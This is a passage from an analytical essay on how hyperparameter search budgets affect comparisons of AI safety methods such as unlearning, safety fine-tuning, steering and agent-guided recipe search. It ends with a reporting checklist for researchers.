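Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They checked whether each measure can distinguish models that saw the material from models that didn't, and whether its result holds after further training or after compressing the model. The four attacks behind the privacy score generally did well on the first test but had the lowest combined scores on the second, between 0.48 and 0.57. SimNPO's large lead over GradDiff therefore depends on the least robust measures tested.

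### Tuning for one score and reporting another

A developer who wants to remove material from an existing model doesn't have a second model trained without that material, so she can't calculate the privacy score during tuning. Dorna and colleagues therefore chose each method's configuration using a score that excluded privacy, then ranked the chosen configurations by the overall score.

The search selects configurations by their score without privacy, which affects the shape of the tuning curve. A longer search improves that score but can lower the overall score if it finds configurations that forget too much. The search may have rejected gentler GradDiff configurations with a better overall score. GradDiff ranked last under this selection rule, but it might do better under a different one.

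The published scores allow another partial reanalysis with the U weights. In a search of $n$ trials from a grid of $B$, the configuration that wins the full search has weight $n/B$. The other scores are unknown but must lie between 0 and 1. At 15 trials, GradDiff's expected score without privacy is therefore at least

$$\frac{15}{20} \times 0.87 \approx 0.65$$

SimNPO can't exceed 0.485 on this score at any budget, because that is the best score in its grid. For the overall score, we still rank the configurations by the score without privacy and apply the same weights to their overall scores. SimNPO then averages at least $\frac{15}{24} \times 0.53 \approx 0.33$. GradDiff averages at most $\frac{15}{20} \times 0.009 + \frac{5}{20} \times 1 \approx 0.26$, even if every rejected configuration had a perfect overall score.

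| Trials | GradDiff, without privacy | SimNPO, without privacy | GradDiff, overall | SimNPO, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | At least 0.52 | At most 0.485 | At most 0.41 | At least 0.26 |
| 15 | At least 0.65 | At most 0.485 | At most 0.26 | At least 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.87 | At most 0.485 | 0.009 | At least 0.44 |

From 15 to 20 trials, GradDiff leads on the score without privacy and SimNPO leads on the overall score, so the winner in this range depends on the choice of score rather than the budget. At smaller budgets, the published numbers aren't enough to tell which method leads on the overall score.

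SimNPO's lead over RMU, 0.53 against 0.52, is too small to establish from these searches which method is better. Dorna and colleagues also didn't report how the methods perform with default settings, so readers can't tell from the published results whether tuning changed the ranking. But they released the models they evaluated, so other researchers could score the rejected configurations and plot the full curves without training more models.

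The comparison also provides little evidence about removing dangerous knowledge. TOFU tests whether a model forgets facts about fictional people that it learned in one short round of fine-tuning. Dangerous knowledge of biology or computer security comes from many documents and overlaps with harmless knowledge, so removing it could require different hyperparameters. The OpenUnlearning software supports WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but the comparison of tuned methods doesn't include it.

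### Safety training that survives later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, for example to adapt it to a customer's images. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this undoes the safety training of image generators, even when the new data is harmless. They compared eleven methods that stop Stable Diffusion from producing images of nudity, violence and similar content. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary captioned photographs and measured whether it produced more harmful images than before.

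Alam and colleagues repeated the test for some of the methods with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Higher learning rates did more damage to the safety training, but the methods stayed in the same order. They concluded that the differences between methods don't depend on one particular learning rate. They presented these results only as a plot. They also described their usual learning rate as in the middle of the range, but the one they list for the main experiments, 0.0001, is at the top.

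This is good evidence that the ranking holds when a customer fine-tunes more or less aggressively. But in this test Alam and colleagues varied the learning rate of the customer's fine-tuning, not the safety methods' own hyperparameters, so the results don't show whether the ranking depends on the safety methods' tuning budget. A method that ranks low might do much better after a search over its own settings.

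The methods' ranking was less stable when the researchers changed which parts of the model the customer fine-tunes. The table shows robustness scores for four of the eleven methods, with their ranks in brackets. Cross-attention layers connect the text prompt to the image, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Method | All weights | Cross-attention layers only | LoRA |
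|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 (1st) | 0.942 (1st) | 0.980 (2nd) |
| UCE | 0.942 (2nd) | 0.786 (3rd) | 0.819 (7th) |
| SalUn | 0.726 (joint 3rd) | 0.869 (2nd) | 1.000 (1st) |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 (8th) | 0.712 (4th) | 0.960 (3rd) |

RECE does well in all three cases, but UCE falls from second to seventh and Scissorhands rises from eighth to third. Over all eleven methods, we calculate a rank correlation of only about 0.61 between the rankings from fine-tuning all weights and from using LoRA, where 1 would mean an identical order. The type of fine-tuning may not be the only cause, since Alam and colleagues trained for 10 to 20 passes over the data when fine-tuning all weights but only 1 to 3 with LoRA.

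The ranking of the methods also depends on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on photographs with English captions, UCE had a robustness score of 0.942 and MACE had 0.657. With Arabic captions, UCE scored 0.506 and MACE scored 0.979. A team choosing between UCE and MACE needs to know how its customers will adapt the model, which it can't learn from a longer hyperparameter search on English data.

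The size of these differences is difficult to interpret. Alam and colleagues define robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in harmfulness after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100. A method whose harmfulness doesn't change should score 0.5. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 corresponds to a harmfulness of 0.2 before fine-tuning, which can fall by 0.2 at most, so its robustness shouldn't exceed about 0.55. The published values are 0.726 to 1.000 in the table above. Either the two scores come from different measurements or the researchers used a different formula from the one they printed. Alam and colleagues themselves advise readers to look at the ranking of the methods on their combined score and not at its absolute size.

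### How many trials would settle a comparison

In the preference-training and unlearning experiments, no method's grid for a language model of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters guarantees a precise curve at moderate budgets. If 27 trials were random draws, an 80% confidence band would have an informative upper limit for only about the first four points of the curve. The published trials come from grids, so the usual bands don't apply to them. Drawing the same number of configurations at random from the same ranges would take no more computing time and would let researchers calculate the bands.

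Bounding the first 20 points takes about 125 random trials per method, which would require a lot of compute for preference training. Gorbatovski and colleagues used eight GPUs for three to six hours per configuration, or 24 to 48 GPU-hours. At that rate, 125 trials would take 125 to 250 GPU-days for one method and 1,000 to 2,000 for all eight methods, compared with about 651 for their whole study. That many trials would be more realistic for unlearning in a 1-billion-parameter model, which Dorna and colleagues ran on a single GPU.

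Teams with less computing time have to choose between trying more configurations and repeating the good ones with new random seeds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* compares how much scores on control tasks vary between configurations and between seeds. Scores varied more between configurations in 92% of cases, or 83% with outlying configurations removed. But the best configurations had much more similar scores, so differences between seeds could matter more when choosing among them.

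For a safety comparison, this suggests trying many configurations once each, then retraining the best few of each method with several seeds. In the unlearning comparison, a team could retrain the leading configurations of SimNPO and RMU to see whether the 0.01 difference persists. The repeated runs should stay out of the tuning curve, because the team would have chosen those configurations for their high scores rather than drawn them at random.

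## What must be reported with a curve, and what papers report

Two teams can run 50 trials of the same method on the same data and get different tuning curves if one team samples from wider hyperparameter ranges, uses early results to choose later trials, or excludes crashed runs. Readers need these details to compare one method's curve with another's, but many papers omit them.

### Wide and narrow search spaces

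Suppose a method works well only if its learning rate lies in an interval whose top is about three times its bottom, or half an order of magnitude. Two teams sample the learning rate uniformly on a logarithmic scale. The first team's range spans five orders of magnitude and contains the whole interval, so each trial has a 10% chance of landing in it. The second team's range also contains the interval but spans only one order of magnitude, so each trial has a 50% chance. For a 95% chance of at least one good configuration, the first team needs 29 trials and the second needs five.

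The gap grows with every hyperparameter that matters. If a second one is equally sensitive and the teams' ranges for it differ in the same way, the share of good settings falls to 1% of the wide space and 25% of the narrow one, so the teams need 299 and 11 trials, respectively. As with DiLoCo, the narrow range makes the method look easy to tune only because someone already knew roughly where the good values were.

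A narrow range can also make a method look worse than it is. If the range misses the good values, the curve flattens early at a mediocre score, and readers can't tell from its shape that better values lie outside the range. For example, ASFT's main grid didn't reach the method's best $\beta$ for the summarisation task.

Readers can correct for a range that is too wide if they have the configuration and score of every trial. The random trials that fall inside a narrower range are a random sample of that range. In the illustration, about ten of the 50 wide-range trials would fall in the other team's range, and a reader could use them to calculate the first ten points of the narrow-range curve. Readers can't widen a narrow search this way, so a team that is unsure should start wide and publish every trial.

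Giving two methods identical ranges doesn't make a comparison fair, because the same learning rate can be low for one method and too high for another. Some methods don't have the same hyperparameters at all. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) made this point about their own comparison of logistic regression with a convolutional network. They concluded that there may be no simple way to make such comparisons fair, and focused on better reporting instead.

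### Setting the ranges in advance

Published search ranges let readers check whether the best value was at the edge of the range. Karnik and Bansal published theirs for a tool that steers language models away from offensive answers. They tuned two variants of the tool on five models, and one of the hyperparameters was a radius that limits how far the tool can move the model's internal state. In six of the ten cases, the best radius was the largest one they tried.

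They also tuned RE-Control, a rival method that steers by taking repeated small steps. For three of the five models, its best setting had the largest step size or number of steps they tried. Searching wider ranges might therefore have improved both methods, and we can't tell from the published scores which would have gained more.

Hyperparameter ranges are more trustworthy when a team sets them before its first trial, because it then can't narrow them around a favourite method's best result. A dated record lets others check when the ranges were set. Dodge, Card and colleagues cite a recommendation by Sculley and colleagues that researchers keep a time-stamped document of their results throughout a project.

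The drawback is that a team usually knows its own method better than the rival's, so its advance guesses will be better for its own. A rule such as "widen the range whenever the best value is at the edge" reduces this problem if the team applies it to every method. After widening a range, the team can't simply pool the old trials with the new ones, because the two sets come from different distributions.

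Another solution is to learn the ranges from data. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues did this for optimizers, but they used most of the tasks from the final comparison to do so. It would be stricter to learn the ranges on some tasks and plot the curves only on others. For safety training, a team could learn each method's ranges on two language models and test on a third. The curve would then show how many trials a user needs when applying those ranges to a new model.

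### When early results guide later trials

For any search, the probability that the best of $n$ trials scores at most $y$ is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(T_n \le y) = P(Y_1 \le y)\,P(Y_2 \le y \mid Y_1 \le y) \cdots P(Y_n \le y \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{n-1} \le y)$$

In random search, each trial independently scores at most $y$ with probability $F(y)$, so the best of $n$ trials scores at most $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$. In an adaptive search, the researcher uses the first score to choose the second configuration. The distribution of the second score then depends on the first score and on how she responds to it, so no single $F$ describes all the trials.

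The unbiased estimator U fails for a related reason. It averages over all groups of $n$ trials as if each could have been a complete search. But the last ten trials of a manual search could not have been one, because the researcher used the earlier results to choose them.

Suppose a researcher tunes by hand and improves steadily, so that her ten trials score 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and so on up to 0.95. The table compares her actual progress with the curve that U would give.

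| Trials $n$ | Actual best so far | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.817 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.863 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.908 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.950 |

U gives an expected score of 0.817 after two trials, but the researcher didn't get above that until her eighth. Real searches are less orderly, but U still makes the method look faster to tune than it was whenever later trials tend to score higher than earlier ones.

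Confidence bands have the same problem because they are computed the same way for adaptive and random searches. An adaptive search often tries many small variations of one promising configuration, and fifty such trials provide less information about the rest of the search space than fifty random ones.

Dodge, Card and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive search can find good configurations sooner, but note that automated adaptive methods are generally less reproducible than random search and harder to run in parallel. They consider manual tuning the least reproducible, because different people make different decisions.

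### What an adaptive search can still show

A team that has run only one adaptive search can plot its best score so far against the number of trials. The plot accurately records that search, but it doesn't estimate what another search would achieve.

A team can estimate the expected best score at a given budget by repeating the whole search from the beginning and averaging the best scores. The trials within each search depend on one another, but the best scores of separate searches are independent, so their average is an unbiased estimate. Even a few repetitions give some indication of the uncertainty. Each search is equally likely to end above or below the true median, so the chance that six searches all end on the same side is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. The range from the worst to the best of six results therefore contains the true median about 97% of the time.

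For searches of 50 trials, this takes 300 training runs, and the interval covers only one budget, not the whole curve. Manual tuning is also hard to repeat, because a person remembers which settings worked last time. The team would need several people who had not seen each other's results.

A less demanding option is to use random search only for evaluation. The team develops its method however it likes, then fixes a search space for every method in the comparison and runs, for example, 50 random trials of each. All the formulas apply to these trials, and the team can still deploy the better configuration it found by hand. The resulting curve describes the performance users can expect from random search, and a skilled tuner may do better. The curve also depends on what the team learned about good ranges during development, which the team should disclose.

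Some adaptive algorithms run a batch of random trials before they start to use the results. If that batch has 20 trials, it supports a valid curve for budgets up to 20.

### A search guided by an AI agent

Automated research agents make adaptive search more common. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to guide a search over safety training recipes, each of which combines a source of attack prompts, a training method, a data mixture and a set of hyperparameters.

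Each round starts with attacks on the current model. The system keeps the attacks that produce unsafe answers and uses them for training. It then compares combinations of attack source and training method in short pilot runs, and trains the two most promising recipes in full runs. If a trained model refuses too many harmless requests or follows instructions less well than the original, the system revises the recipe and tries again. The safest model that passes these checks becomes the starting point for the next round.

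By our count, the default limits allow up to 26 trials per round: nine pilots, one pilot with more data, and 16 full-length runs. These trials are far from independent draws, because the pilot results determine which recipes get full training, the full-training results determine the revisions, and every new round starts from a different model.

Pilot scores and full-length scores don't come from the same distribution. In a search on the language model Qwen3.6-27B, one recipe's pilot model gave unsafe answers to 16% of the prompts in H-CoT, a set of attacks on a model's written reasoning, compared with 26% after full-length training. Zheng and colleagues point out that the data mixture also changed, so the rise can't be attributed to training length alone. Still, a curve that pooled pilot and full-length scores would not accurately describe either kind.

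Zheng and colleagues ran the search once on each of four language models, and they acknowledge that these single-run comparisons don't establish statistical significance. Repeating the search several times on one of the models would show how much the final safety score varies by chance.

Another useful experiment would run random search over the same recipe space with the same computing time. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the agent's choices rather than from trying many recipes. This matters for the comparison with A3, an earlier automated method for safety fine-tuning. ReSI's recipe space includes A3-style training, and the winning recipes for two of the four models use it. On those two models, ReSI's advantage over A3 must come from the attack data, the other settings and the repeated rounds, all of which depend on search effort. Zheng and colleagues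 describe how they evaluated A3 but not how many configurations it tried.

### What counts as a trial

Multiplying the number of trials by their average compute works when every trial of a method is the same kind of job. In ReSI, supervised pilots run for 128 training steps and full runs for 512, while reinforcement-learning pilots run for 8 iterations and full runs for 62. The ten pilots in a round therefore use only about as much compute as two full runs, so counting all 26 trials equally would badly distort the horizontal axis.

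The work also includes more than training. Before any pilot begins, three automated attack methods run on the whole pool of training prompts, and another language model judges the answers. If a method needs fresh attacks in every round, its budget should include them.

For some methods, the number of configurations is a nearly meaningless measure of effort. Chittepu and colleagues calculated their weight on harmfulness, $\lambda$, from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. Once the model had written those 40,000 answers and the graders had scored them, testing another value of $\lambda$ took only arithmetic. They recalculated $\lambda$ for 10,000 resampled sets of prompts in about two minutes. Counting every value as a trial would greatly overstate the tuning effort, while counting the whole calculation as one trial would leave out the work of generating and scoring the answers.

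Hours on a stated type of machine are a better unit here, but they don't include the compute needed to use the method afterwards. Chittepu and colleagues' best version writes 20 answers to every request and keeps one, while a fine-tuned model takes longer to prepare but writes only one answer. A tuning curve shows only the preparation, so researchers should report the compute used per request next to it.

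Crashed runs should be counted too. Suppose a team launches 50 random trials and 15 fail because the learning rate was too high. If the team plots only the 35 that finished, the curve at five trials shows the expected best of five successful runs, and a user would need about seven attempts to get that many. Giving each failed trial the worst possible score corrects this. A run that stopped because of a power cut can be repeated instead, since the configuration didn't cause the failure.

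### Tuning that nobody counted

A method's default settings and usual ranges often come from years of other people's experiments. Dodge, Card and colleagues note that researchers often can't measure how much this experience has narrowed the ranges for popular models. Tuning left out of the reported search budget can therefore favour an old baseline, or a new method if its inventors adjusted it for months before the first counted trial.

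Whether to count earlier tuning depends on what the reader wants to know. A user who copies good ranges from a paper doesn't have to rerun the trials that found them, so for her the curve can start at zero. Someone deciding which of two research ideas is better should want those trials included, or at least their number reported.

Lourie and colleagues say that poor handling of hyperparameters has led to false scientific conclusions, such as the belief that developers should increase the size of language models faster than the amount of training data.

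A comparison at unequal budgets can still support a conclusion if the method with the smaller budget scores higher. Suppose method A has a higher expected score after 10 trials than method B has after 100. True tuning curves never fall, so between 10 and 100 trials A stays at or above its 10-trial score and B stays at or below its 100-trial score, which means A leads throughout that range. If A had the 100 trials and B the 10, A's higher score could come from the method, the budget or both.

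Dodge, Card and colleagues give the example of a language model that Melis and colleagues tuned with 1,500 rounds of Bayesian optimisation. A new model that beats it after a smaller search is probably better, but one that loses may only need more tuning.

The same reasoning applies to baselines run with published settings. Chittepu and colleagues used the settings from the original papers for two fine-tuning methods, Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO, but trained different language models. Safe-RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, and more tuning could only have strengthened that result. The new method's lead over SafeDPO in helpfulness is less certain, because SafeDPO might improve with settings chosen for these models.

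Researchers can also measure how much performance they lose by leaving a hyperparameter at its default instead of tuning it. Weerts and colleagues call this loss "tuning risk". Lourie and colleagues measured it for the number of passes over the data when training DeBERTaV3.

### Fifty papers from 2018

Dodge, Card and colleagues checked how much researchers disclosed in 50 papers drawn at random from EMNLP 2018, a natural language processing conference. All 50 contained experiments. The table shows how many reported each item.

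| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Division into training, validation and test data | 92% |
| Best hyperparameter settings | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Computing equipment | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

None of the 50 papers reported everything. While 74% gave at least some of their best hyperparameter settings, only five papers gave the number of trials and only four gave the ranges searched. At most four therefore reported both, and without both a reader can't judge how hard the method was to tune.

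Three quarters of the papers reported test results without validation scores, so readers couldn't compare the two to see whether the search had overfitted the validation data. Missing validation scores also make replication harder on public leaderboards with a hidden test set, because researchers must use one of a limited number of submissions to check their reimplementation of a model.

Dodge, Card and colleagues contrast two papers on the language model BERT. The original paper describes some of the experimental setup but gives no specific budget. In a follow-up, Phang and colleagues published the distribution of validation scores and stated that their results were the best of 20 or 100 random initialisations. Readers can therefore tell how much work it takes to get a similar result and how much of that result might be luck.

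With only 50 papers, the percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 22% for the share that reported the number of trials and about 2% to 19% for the share that reported the search ranges, so both shares are low even at the upper ends. The sample's age is a greater limitation. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began to require a reproducibility checklist with every submission in 2019, after these papers appeared, so the audit can't show what researchers report now.

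### Tuning in three recent safety papers

The papers on steering, on the harm weight $\lambda$ and on ReSI illustrate how differently safety researchers disclose their tuning, but they are not a representative sample.

| | Karnik and Bansal | Chittepu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for their own method | All values tried and the values chosen | Number of prompts and answers used to calculate $\lambda$ | Default limits, winning recipes and one worked example |
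| Treatment of baselines | One tuned, one left at its default settings | Published settings for the two fine-tuning methods | Evaluation settings, but no tuning budget |
| Data used to choose settings | The test set of one benchmark | Prompts from the training set | Validation prompts that partly overlap with the final tests |

Karnik and Bansal list their hyperparameter values in enough detail to count the combinations. For most models, they list 20 combinations for each variant of their own method and 48 for RE-Control, although 13 of the 48 set the step size or the number of steps to zero and so change nothing. If they ran every combination, RE-Control had more trials than their own method, so a shorter search can't explain its lower safety scores.

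The other baseline, SAP, used only its default settings. On Llama 2 7B, it flagged almost every answer, while RE-Control flagged almost none. This could mean that the methods can't separate safe from unsafe answers, or only that their thresholds suited different data. A curve of detection against threshold for each monitor would have shown which, without further training.

Chittepu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on training prompts and evaluated it on test prompts, which avoids selection bias in the final scores. They also plotted average helpfulness and harm over a range of $\lambda$, so readers can see how much the choice matters. They also chose the limit on harm, which differed between the two language models because one was already much less harmful before they applied any safety method. For that model, they published results for eight limits, the strictest of which the method couldn't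 meet.

*ReSI* discloses a lot about its search, but it is clearer about what the search was allowed to do than about what it did. The default settings stop the search after three rounds. But Zheng and colleagues report that the search on DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped after three accepted updates because no candidate in the next round passed, which implies a fourth round. They don't report how many trials were run to produce each final model.

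They warn that their results on H-CoT, harmless requests and instruction following aren't independent evidence, because they used some of the same prompts to choose recipes and to measure the final models. The overlap could be complete for H-CoT, since the validation set and the final test each contain 50 prompts.

Chance can have a large effect on results from such small sets. In the Qwen search, the system chose a model from training step 20 over one from step 50. The step-20 model gave two unsafe answers to the H-CoT prompts and none to 128 other prompts, while the step-50 model gave four and one. The results on X-Teaming, a set of attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation, are stronger evidence because the search didn't use X-Teaming to choose between recipes.

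All three papers report more about tuning than most papers in the 2018 sample, but none reports enough to plot a tuning curve. Karnik and Bansal came closest, omitting only the scores of the settings they rejected.

### A reporting list

In their checklist, Dodge, Card and colleagues ask researchers to report the search ranges, the number of trials, the method of choosing configurations, the criterion for picking the best, the winning configuration and the curve. They also ask for the computing equipment, running times, data splits, validation scores and code. The list below adapts their checklist to comparisons of safety methods and adds earlier tuning, failed runs and the treatment of baselines.

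- **Search space:** the range and probability distribution of every hyperparameter, when the team set them, and any later changes.
- **Trials:** the number launched for each method, including baselines, pilots and failed runs.
- **Earlier tuning:** the source of any default settings or inherited ranges, with the number of trials behind them if anyone knows it.
- **Choice of configurations:** random, grid, manual, algorithmic or agent-guided, and for adaptive searches the number of complete repetitions.
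- **Selection rule:** the safety score, the weight on usefulness or the minimum required, the grader, and any prompts that also appear in the final test.
- **Cost:** the average time per trial on a stated machine, the cost of generating attacks or other data, and the cost per request after deployment.
- **Results:** a file with every configuration, its validation scores and its random seed.
- **Curve:** the estimator, whether it shows the mean or the median, and a confidence band with its stated probability.
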